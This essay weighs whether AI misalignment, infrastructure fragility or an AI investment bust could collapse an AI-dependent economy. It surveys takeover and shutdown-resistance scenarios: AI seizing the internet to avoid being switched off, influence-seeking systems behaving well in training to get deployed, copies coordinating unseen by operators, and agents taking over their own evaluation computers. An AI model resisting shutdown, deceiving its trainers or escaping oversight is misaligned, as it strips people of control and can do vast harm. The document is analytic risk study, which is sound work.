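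In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a scenario in which the threat of economic collapse protects AI systems from shutdown. The systems do something very harmful, such as shutting down American air traffic control for several weeks, and governments try to take them offline. The systems respond by taking over the internet. People can then stop them only by shutting down the internet, which would cost tens of trillions of dollars, collapse supply chains and perhaps cause millions of deaths.

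In an AI-dependent economy, AI systems might not have to take over the internet to avoid being shut down, because switching them off would cut essential supplies. In response to the idea that we could simply turn off a dangerous AI, Nielsen doubts that we could easily turn off Facebook or X, because society has built so much around them and powerful interests would defend them.

However, much of this reply applies to any intelligent opponent. A navy blockading Taiwan or a group of saboteurs can also pick its moment and prevent repairs. The reply gives good reasons to fear a deliberate attack more than an accident of the same initial size. Whether an AI system would be the attacker depends on Carlsmith's disputed premises.

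### What such a system would need

In his second lecture, Christiano listed the abilities that a takeover might draw on. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that current systems are adept at complex cyberattacks on businesses and governments. Such attacks are on record. He also forecast that more powerful systems could manipulate people, create new weapons, and commandeer robots and infrastructure. The closest precedent may be the hack of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Wiblin notes, however, that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

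People who make this argument sometimes take coordination too much for granted. Copies of a model can share a kind of goal without sharing a plan. Each of the wholesalers' agents would try to fill its own employer's shelves, and so would compete with every other copy. To act together, the copies would need an aim they could all serve better by cooperating, and a way to communicate without their operators noticing. Models from other developers would not necessarily join in, and some would probably help with the defence.

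How much any of this matters also depends on the strength of the defence. Sienicki and Sienicki express the relationship as a gap that changes over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap between them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a growing gap does not prove that control has failed, because existing safeguards might have plenty of margin. A gap that stays the same could already be unsafe.

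A hostile AI would also depend on the supply chain that the infrastructure case describes. In Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, the blogger Scott Alexander concedes that an AI which killed everyone at once would soon lose its power plants and data centres and "die" too. He thinks it could avoid this by behaving like an ordinary AI product until companies had deployed it everywhere and it was doing most of the world's work.

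Keeping the power on would be a more urgent problem than replacing chips. If 10% of chips failed each year, as in the earlier illustration, 59% would still be working after five years. But power stations need constant fuel and maintenance, and people still do most of that work. Until robots can replace those people, a misaligned system that plans ahead has a strong reason to keep much of the economy running. The systems most likely to wreck an economy may therefore be less capable ones that don't protect their own power supply, or ones already fighting an attempt to shut them down.

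An AI takeover and an economic collapse are different events, and either could happen without the other. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, illustrates the difference. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes its account of an AI that ends poverty and cures most diseases, then covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. The economy booms until mid-2030, when the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

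### What experts have said about takeover and extinction

Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what people intend, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking only for himself in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that even the American president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the transition.

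He gave no single probability. In Wiblin's transcript, he says that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events exists, so any number is a subjective opinion. He would expect roughly even odds if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower because they won't go that fast, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

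His more specific estimates have gone up, though they may not all describe the same event. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. On 16 November, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if development does not slow. Part of the increase may reflect a real change of mind, since Infobae reports that he had raised his estimate of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, while calling the data weak.

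Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the safety limits of AI systems, estimated in September 2026 that there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. This was a personal estimate about future systems, and he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said 10% was not an unreasonable estimate.

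Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term, but he accepts that AI could worsen serious risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Antena 3 quotes him from an earlier interview, so he was not answering Christiano directly. Pinker, a psychologist who has doubted such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, distinguishes AI safety from what he calls AI doom. His essay responds to Alexander, whose estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from one in five to one in three.

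If AI killed everyone, the supply of essential goods would end too, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's 10% must think an AI-caused collapse at least that likely over the same decade. Christiano's estimates don't imply a minimum, because AI could take over by his definition while essential goods were still being supplied. Doubts about extinction, like Marcus's, are compatible with a substantial risk of collapse. People live in many places and can adapt to a great deal, so an event could ruin an economy for years without coming close to killing everyone.

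No one quoted here compares the risk from misaligned AI with the risk from chips, power and data centres, so someone could accept all these numbers and still think infrastructure failure is more likely to cause a collapse.

### Putting a price on loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research try to measure how bad these events could be. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate the harm.

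One taxonomy grades AI incidents by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database against instructions. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, with human extinction as the main example. A deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of harm, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 American government risk assessment. Of the 12 scenarios considered, eight are bounded and four end in extinction. An economic collapse would be a severe case of bounded loss of control, because people could eventually recover from it.

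To estimate the costs, Stix and colleagues mostly looked for something comparable that had already happened or that economists had already modelled.

| Scenario | Comparison | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security AI locks staff out of critical systems | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole United States | $13.3 trillion |
| Grid AI imposes long blackouts | 5–15% of electricity demand unmet for three months in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion |
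| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| People struggle to shut down a web of automated production | First three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| Military AI sets off an arms race and skirmishes in Asia | Conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion |

The hurricane figure depends heavily on which storm is used for comparison. Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87% of the island's annual output. Applying that percentage to the whole American economy gives $25.4 trillion. A similar calculation for Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey, gives $1.28 trillion. The published estimate is the simple average of these two numbers, which differ by a factor of 20. A geometric average, which is often more suitable for such a wide range, would be $5.7 trillion.

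Hurricanes also differ from a software lockout in ways that could make the estimate too high or too low. Much of a hurricane's cost is wrecked buildings and power lines, whereas staff who regained control of their computers would find the buildings intact. But Puerto Rico could get help from a mainland that Maria had not touched, and a country hit everywhere at once would have less help available.

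In the Playbook's low case for a blackout, 5% of demand goes unmet for three months and customers lose about 82 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss is $0.82 trillion. (The Playbook misprints this as $0.82 billion, but its average uses the correct figure.) The high case is 15% of demand at $15,000 per megawatt-hour, or $3.69 trillion. Those prices come from outages of 8 to 16 hours. A months-long shortage could cost more per hour as stocks run out, or less as people adapt.

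A more basic weakness is that Stix and colleagues plot severity against persistence but use the same dollar figure for both, so every scenario falls on one diagonal line. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but say the two roughly match in these 12 cases. The graph therefore doesn't separate short, expensive disasters from long, steadily damaging ones, even though duration is much of the difference between an outage and a collapse.

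The method also does little to identify causes. The figure for the military scenario comes from two estimates of the economic damage from a conflict over Taiwan. The infrastructure case uses the same kind of estimate, but here it is counted as a cost of losing control of AI. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios.

They do argue that some loss of control is highly likely once advanced systems have enough capability and access to cause it. The trigger could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, such as an ordinary software error, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Their claim that loss of control is highly likely holds if the yearly risk stays constant. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.99ⁿ over n years, which is about 10% after ten years and 63% after a hundred. But if better safeguards halved the risk every year,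 the cumulative chance would never exceed 2%.

The blackout scenario is the most relevant to economic collapse. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2025 essay by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. In it, American utilities give AI systems control of much of the grid, and the systems turn out to be optimising for the wrong target. Blackouts get longer, so people buy batteries, which adds to demand, and the systems respond by restricting battery production. By 2028 some of the systems block human intervention entirely. Governments then withdraw AI from critical infrastructure, but public services degrade without it and unrest grows.

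Misaligned behaviour starts this crisis, but part of the harm comes after the misaligned systems are removed. The $2.26 trillion covers only undelivered electricity, not the cost of running everything else without AI. That cost would depend on whether hospitals, water companies and railways still had the staff and equipment to manage.

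## The case that collapse would need both

Removing a misaligned AI system can also do damage. In the Loss of Control Playbook's blackout scenario, public services degrade once governments withdraw AI. Several researchers describe catastrophes that arise from this kind of interaction between dependence and misalignment. Dependence on automation determines how much harm a badly behaved system can do, and the system's behaviour helps determine whether people can recover.

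Read strictly, the claim that a collapse would need both causes means that neither fragile dependence nor misaligned AI could bring down an economy without the other. The researchers discussed here mostly support a looser reading, in which either might be enough but each makes the other more likely or more harmful. They were writing about human extinction or a permanent loss of control, so their arguments need some adapting to an economic collapse that people could eventually repair.

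### A local shock and many automated systems

Christiano set out an early version of this case in a blog post, *What failure looks like* (2019). Its first half concerns stand-in measures such as the number of reported crimes, which an AI system could reduce by discouraging people from reporting them. As companies and governments automate, more of society optimizes for measures like this one. People notice where the measures differ from what they want and make corrections, until the corrections become too complicated and they have to automate those as well.

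In the second half, some systems learn to seek influence and behave well during training so that developers deploy them. Christiano did not know how common such systems would be, but he expected developers to have trouble detecting and removing them.

Dependence makes bad behaviour by influence-seeking systems more damaging, and it is also part of the reason for that behaviour. While people can still recover from a widespread failure of automation, such a system does best by staying useful, because people would remove it if it misbehaved. Once they can no longer recover, it has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from controlling whatever is left after a catastrophe, even though its goals haven't changed.

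The catastrophe probably starts during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems respond badly to the local shock and turn it into a larger disturbance. That puts other systems in situations unlike any in their training, where they also start to fail, and frightened people make mistakes too.

Much of this could happen without hidden goals. If several companies had trained their ordering software on ten years of ordinary demand, all of it might respond to an invasion in similarly absurd ways. Christiano accepts that the immediate damage might look like any other breakdown of a complex system. He thinks the main difference comes afterwards, when people have to rebuild alongside influence-seeking systems they probably cannot get rid of.

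In the comments on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the world would stay in such a half-controlled state for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align the rest and undo much of the drift, and that if they could no longer do that, they would soon lose control almost completely. Christiano's best guess in 2019 was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe. His remarks in Toronto in November 2026 were much less hopeful.

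### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a catastrophe that happens without a shock. Software companies start selling AI that can run a business. Firms that let it make decisions negotiate faster and produce more cheaply than their competitors, which fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other, and eventually form a "production web" that can operate without anything from outside it.

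Consumers get many cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people are sure the companies are not acting in their interest, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, governments demand regular reports from companies on their activities, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting or closing one company would change little, because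 competition would push others along the same path.

Christiano and another AI researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, objected in the comments that the companies' AI systems must already be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Christiano argued that an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would also automate everything and trade at full speed, but the shareholders would receive the proceeds. It would tell the board that the whole industry was heading for disaster.

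Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, the AI chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to decide more on its own, even after the AI warns that the results will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating more, but they never reach an agreement. Critch added that tiny shortfalls in alignment can matter, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That arithmetic applies only if the shortfalls compound and nobody corrects them.

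Christiano was not persuaded. He considered a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a central example of misalignment. He also doubted that owners who set some resources aside for human needs would fall far behind their competitors. If one group reinvested 95% of its income while others reinvested 99%, he estimated that the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is smaller, at about 31%.

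Shulman thought a handful of governments were powerful enough to force a slowdown, and would do so if honest AI advisers warned them that the alternative was extinction. Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that a race between cultures to give up control would cause extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

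This dispute is partly about what "misaligned" means. On the definition used here, Christiano and Kosoy are right that the production web is full of misaligned behaviour. Critch explains why nobody corrects it. Each board knows about the drift but tolerates it for fear of losing to a rival. A reviewer of Critch's post questioned how strong that fear would be, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. Most executives reported only shallow use of AI at the start of 2026, which supports this doubt, at least about the speed of the process.

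### An economy that no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy even if every AI system followed its instructions. They think the economy serves people fairly well largely because it depends on their labour and spending. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by producing things and spend it on what they want, so firms make those things. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and people would have less influence over what firms produce.

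In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments while controlling an ever smaller part of a growing economy. In the worse one, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need. GDP could rise throughout, so the usual statistics might not show that essential goods were no longer reaching people.

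Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem to the government. A state funded by its workers' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably content. A state funded by AI profits might not have to, even though people would depend on it for their income. Some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens for a similar reason.

This argument does not fit well with the claim that a collapse would need both causes, because it requires neither an infrastructure failure nor a misaligned system in the usual sense. The danger is that AI keeps working, but for the wrong ends. The argument also assumes that AI becomes a better substitute for people in nearly all work, which no economy has yet experienced.

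However, one of its steps bears directly on fragility. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it can. A country could therefore lose its accountants or dispatchers years before it had reliable software to do their jobs. If the software later failed, few people would be left to take over.

### Slow damage and a final push

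*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes sudden AI catastrophes from ones that build up. A "decisive" catastrophe is abrupt and large-scale, such as a takeover by one superintelligent system that can reach nearly every part of society. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions, each in its own part of society. The disruptions interact and wear down society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

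She illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, rival blocs have split the world economy, and fabricated videos have made it hard to know what to believe. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable. In the turmoil, AI systems that used to make minor errors make serious ones, including in healthcare and communications. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

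An attack on three continents' power grids would be terrible at any time, but Kasirzadeh argues that earlier damage could make it impossible to recover from. Misaligned AI plays a smaller part in her scenario than the term "AI-driven" might suggest, because people carry out much of the manipulation and surveillance on purpose. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, because essential supplies mostly held up.

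The accounts divide the three stages of a collapse as follows:

| Account | Trigger | Spread | Failed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2019) | War, disaster or cyberattack | Automated systems fail together, and some seize the opportunity | People cannot manage without the systems or remove them |
| Critch | No single event; firms compete to automate | AI-run firms drift from their owners' wishes | People need the firms' goods, and the firms defend themselves |
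| Kulveit and colleagues | No single event; AI becomes cheaper than labour | Losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics reinforce each other | People no longer have the income or political power to reverse the change |
| Kasirzadeh | Cyberattack on power grids | Blackouts hit weakened markets and error-prone AI systems | Distrust and conflict prevent a joint response |

Only Christiano and Kasirzadeh describe a sudden loss of essential services, so their accounts are closest to an economic collapse. The role of misaligned behaviour is clearest in Christiano's and Critch's accounts. In every account except Kasirzadeh's, recovery fails mainly because people rely on an automated economy they can no longer control.

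### Accidents without a culprit

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more general explanation of how several modest faults can combine into a disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable, even if rare, in some technologies because they are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes.

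His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was fairly ordinary, and the operators' decision made sense given what they could see.

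Perrow thought that organisations could not fully solve this problem. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, whereas tightly coupled ones need strict central procedures because there is no time to improvise. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of control at once. Safety devices help, but they also add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. Critch similarly argues that tightly coupled systems often need more tight connections to patch the problems that earlier ones cause.

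Automation can produce such accidents without any AI. In August 2017 the USS John McCain, an American destroyer, collided with an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), the navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. The navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on sailors trained on older equipment, so blaming the crew or the software alone would leave out part of the cause.

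Perrow's critics point to organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied several, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Perrow's defenders can reply that a good record over a few decades does not rule out a later disaster. But that reply makes the theory hard to disprove, because any system without an accident might not have had one yet.

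Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, argued in 1999 that the theory applies to only a small class of accidents and that its key terms are too vague to measure. Many well-known disasters had more familiar causes, such as managers who ignored warnings or cut maintenance. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for trouble than for estimating how often it will occur.

The critics' evidence is only partly reassuring for an AI-dependent economy. The organisations they studied stayed safe largely because they had experienced staff who practised for emergencies, and an automated business is tempted to do without such staff. Perrow's theory also leaves out systems that actively resist repair, which is why Christiano distinguishes his scenario from a normal accident.

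### The shutdown problem

Switching off a misaligned system is the most obvious remedy, and dependence makes it more expensive. Suppose officials suspect that an AI system used across the economy is misaligned. Let p be the probability that they are right, H the harm the system would do if they are right and leave it running, and S the cost of switching it off. If they simply compare expected costs, they should switch it off when

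p × H > S, or equivalently p > S ÷ H.

In a hypothetical case, H is $2 trillion. If human staff can take over most of the work, a shutdown might cost $20 billion, so officials should shut the system down if they think the chance that it is misaligned is above 1%. If few people can still do the work and a shutdown costs $1 trillion, they should shut it down only if they think the chance is above 50%. If a shutdown costs $3 trillion, they would leave the system running even if they were certain that it was misaligned.

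Dependence also raises the harm from misalignment, because a system that runs more of the economy can damage more of it. If H grows as fast as S, the required level of suspicion stays the same. But the losses from a shutdown are immediate and fairly predictable, while the harm from misalignment is uncertain and may come later. Elected officials are likely to give more weight to the losses that voters would feel right away.

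Waiting for better evidence can also backfire. Suppose new evidence makes officials 10 percentage points more confident each year that something is wrong, but growing dependence on AI raises the level of confidence they need to act by 15 points a year. They then fall 5 points further short of that level each year, even though their suspicion is growing.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take work back from AI. They might have nobody comparably efficient to give it to, and the AI systems might be able to stop them. Only the second problem requires misaligned AI, which would also need a good deal of power. Both problems occur in one version of Critch's story, in which some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but governments cannot do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend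 on those companies to survive.

How much disruption a shutdown would cause also depends on infrastructure. A country that used AI systems from three developers, each with spare computing capacity, could switch off one and move its work to the other two. During a long chip shortage there might be no spare capacity, so the same shutdown would interrupt essential services. A chip shortage could therefore make a misaligned system harder to remove, even if the system became no more capable or hostile. Having three developers would not help much if all three systems shared the same flaw.

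None of this makes delegation to AI irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep real decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can change the arrangement. But trained staff and spare equipment cost money every year, which puts firms that keep them at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. Christiano expected that a large-scale effort to reduce dependence might be very expensive. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every firm in an essential industry to keep a fallback.

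### What the combined case predicts

The most serious objection to blaming both causes is that the answer could fit any outcome. AI, infrastructure and dependence will all play some part in any collapse of an AI-dependent economy. One could blame automation for spreading a collapse that began with a flood, or blame dependence for the severity of one that began with an AI system. Christiano acknowledged a similar difficulty when he spoke to Filan. He said that one could reasonably count nuclear war as a risk of the industrial revolution, but that counting this way would turn a great many future dangers into AI risks.

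Kasirzadeh responds to a related complaint, that her accumulative model is too complex to predict anything. She thinks the complexity is a reason to monitor how disruptions build up and to look for early warning signs. But she leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work, and until someone does that, no observation could show that a threshold was in the wrong place.

The strict claim that a collapse needs both causes implies that an infrastructure failure could not cause one if AI systems behaved well, and that misaligned AI could not cause one if people could manage without AI. Both implications look doubtful. A long war that destroyed power stations could leave a country without food and water even if all its software worked perfectly. An AI system that released a biological weapon could ruin an economy that barely used AI. The looser claim, that each cause makes the other worse,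 is more plausible, but it needs evidence and is much harder to test.

Ordinary emergencies could provide some evidence. If Christiano is right that AI systems fail together in unfamiliar conditions, a storm or a strike should do more damage in heavily automated industries than in similar industries that rely on people, even where the AI keeps running. He also warned that a society that dealt well with small failures might see no medium-sized ones before a very large one. If so, an absence of medium-sized failures would be hard to interpret, since a safe system would also have none.

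Critch's account implies that countries with strict rules on automated companies will loosen them or fall behind, and that fixing one company will not slow its industry. A lasting international agreement, or a strictly regulated country that kept up with its rivals, would be evidence against his account.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. If AI did much of the work in an economy and labour's share stayed near 60%, their argument would look weaker. But in the simplified model they use as an illustration, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so several good years would not rule out a later collapse.

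A single firm could test whether the shutdown problem is getting worse by planning a day without AI each year. If staff are losing the skills they would need to take over, that day should cost the firm more each year, even if its use of AI hasn't grown.

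## The case that the cause would be neither

There are two arguments that neither fragile infrastructure nor misaligned AI would cause a collapse. One is that investors would stop funding the AI boom before chips ran short, and an economy that had come to rely on their spending would collapse as a result. The other is that people and organisations take up AI slowly and adapt to shocks fairly well, so neither kind of failure is likely to lead to a collapse.

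### Borrowing against revenue that may not come

A company that builds a data centre has to pay for it before knowing how much customers will spend on its services. If the company uses past profits and customers spend less than expected, its shareholders lose money. If it borrows, its lenders can lose money too. Those lenders may include pension funds, so the losses could reach people who have nothing to do with the AI industry.

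In *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute, the economist L. Randall Wray (2026) argues that the financing of the boom resembles the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis more than the dot-com bubble. Some tech companies borrow through special purpose vehicles, separate companies whose debts stay out of the parent's accounts. Morgan Stanley arranged one for Meta. Elon Musk's xAI turned to one that might borrow $20 billion, buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. Other lenders accept the chips as collateral, although nobody knows what a three-year-old chip will sell for once faster ones are available.

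Suppliers also invest in their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports higher sales and the developer gets more computing power, but no user has paid for anything yet. If paying users don't come, the chipmaker loses a big customer at the same time as its investment loses value. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, which Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) wrote for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), counts 14 such deals since 2023. Investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

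Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks, is another weak point. The funds' loans run for years, but many of their investors expect to be able to withdraw money sooner. In the spring of 2026, five big managers, including Blackstone and KKR, limited withdrawals, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. In *Russell's Teapot* (2026), the economist Servaas Storm says these investors were worried about loans to software companies, which they feared AI would make obsolete, but he sees more danger in loans to data centres.

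Storm lists private credit as one of four warning signs, along with cash shortages at AI firms, a price war, and the rising energy costs and interest rates that followed US tariffs and the Iran war. But he thinks the boom would fail even without them. In his view, AI tools save some labour, but staff have to supervise them and correct their errors, so the net gain in productivity is too small to justify the spending.

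### How a bust would spread

Wray attributes 40% of American growth in the first half of 2025 to the AI boom. Storm attributes half of the whole year's growth to data-centre investment. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so the economy can slow even if AI investment just levels off. In an economy of $100 billion, AI investment that goes from $2 billion to $3 billion adds one percentage point to growth. If it stays at $3 billion the next year, it adds nothing, and if it drops back to $2 billion, it subtracts about a point.

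Hardware exporters such as South Korea and Malaysia would share the loss with the United States, because much of American AI investment is spent on imported equipment. In October 2026 the IMF expected these imports to offset AI's boost to American growth, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*.

Wray uses an equation associated with the economist Michał Kalecki to explain where profits come from. In its simplest form, workers spend all their wages on consumer goods, and wages are the only cost of making those goods. Call wages in consumer industries C and wages in investment industries, such as data-centre construction, V. Consumer businesses then take in C + V and pay out C, so

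Profit = (C + V) − C = V

Wray aims to show that an economy in which robots did all the work would pay no wages with which people could buy its output. The equation also shows how an investment bust would hurt consumer businesses, which lose a dollar of profit for each dollar of wages that data-centre builders stop paying. Savings, taxes, government spending and trade make this relationship less exact in a real economy. Households whose shares have lost value would probably also cut their spending.

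In the IMF's scenario for such a bust, disappointing returns make AI investment and asset prices fall sharply. This leaves world GDP 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). The IMF thought even this was unlikely to cause a global recession. The world loss is about a fifth of what Bloomberg Economics expects from the first year of a blockade of Taiwan, and even that would fall short of a collapse.

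But the IMF has become more worried about how far a bust could spread. In October 2025 its then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that companies were funding the boom mainly with equity, so a correction need not spread through the financial system, according to Realtid's *IMF*. In April 2026 the IMF still considered the effect on financial stability modest. By October it was warning about debt. The largest cloud and data-centre companies had issued 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Realtid adds that the Bank of England had raised similar concerns in July, when losses on AI shares forced a heavily indebted hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to sell some of its holdings.

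The IMF also tested how banks would cope with an AI slowdown combined with trouble in bond markets. Their capital held up well overall. But banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets ended the test with weak capital, compared with 18% a year earlier, as MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports.

### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Storm wrote in April 2026 that the bubble had peaked and was about to pop. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, went on to set a record on 6 October before it began to fall. Its worst day was 5 November.

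| | Change on 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | down 5.5% |
| S&P 500 | down about 4.4% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | down about 12% |
| Nvidia | down 9.3%, or more than $440 billion |
| AMD and Micron | down about 17% each |
| Alphabet and Amazon | down 2.2% each |

These figures come from Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*, which notes that the Nasdaq closed more than 10% below its record. Investors feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would lead to restrictions on new data centres. UBS analysts thought pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Higher interest rates were already making it harder for smaller companies to borrow. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had fallen by at least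 half since the October record, and the price of insuring its debt against default reached a new high.

Shares fell again on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below target. Part of the fall had little to do with demand for AI, because Nvidia was also about to miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

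The wider economy held up much better. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November after adding 144,000 in October. Unemployment fell to 4%, the lowest since January 2025, but an economist quoted by Xinhua attributed this more to people leaving the workforce than to hiring. Consumer sentiment improved in December, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that month, which central banks rarely do when they expect an economy to collapse. Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the consultancy RSM US, said in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* that the AI bubble was deflating rather than bursting.

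Two months is too short to judge the finance argument. Builders don't abandon half-finished data centres as soon as share prices fall, and the damage in the IMF's scenario takes until 2028 to unfold. The autumn does show that AI shares can lose a great deal of value without an immediate fall in the supply of anything essential.

### How much protection profits give

The usual reply to Wray and Storm is that most of the spending comes from companies that can afford it. The IMF says the core AI companies have been profitable so far, which makes their share prices easier to justify (Bentzien, 2026, *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*). Wray accepts that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and others have clear sources of revenue, unlike many dot-com start-ups. Storm's own figures also support the reply. He uses Morgan Stanley estimates from March 2026 that big technology companies will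 spend about $811 billion on cloud computing for the year, with Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta accounting for 77% of it.

But these companies are borrowing more, and Realtid reports that their free cash flow, the money left after investment, is shrinking fast. Some of the profits also depend on a few buyers. According to Storm, more than half of Nvidia's revenue comes from three customers. And profits protect lenders better than the economy. If Alphabet halved its investment, it could still pay its debts, but builders, chipmakers and their employees would lose work.

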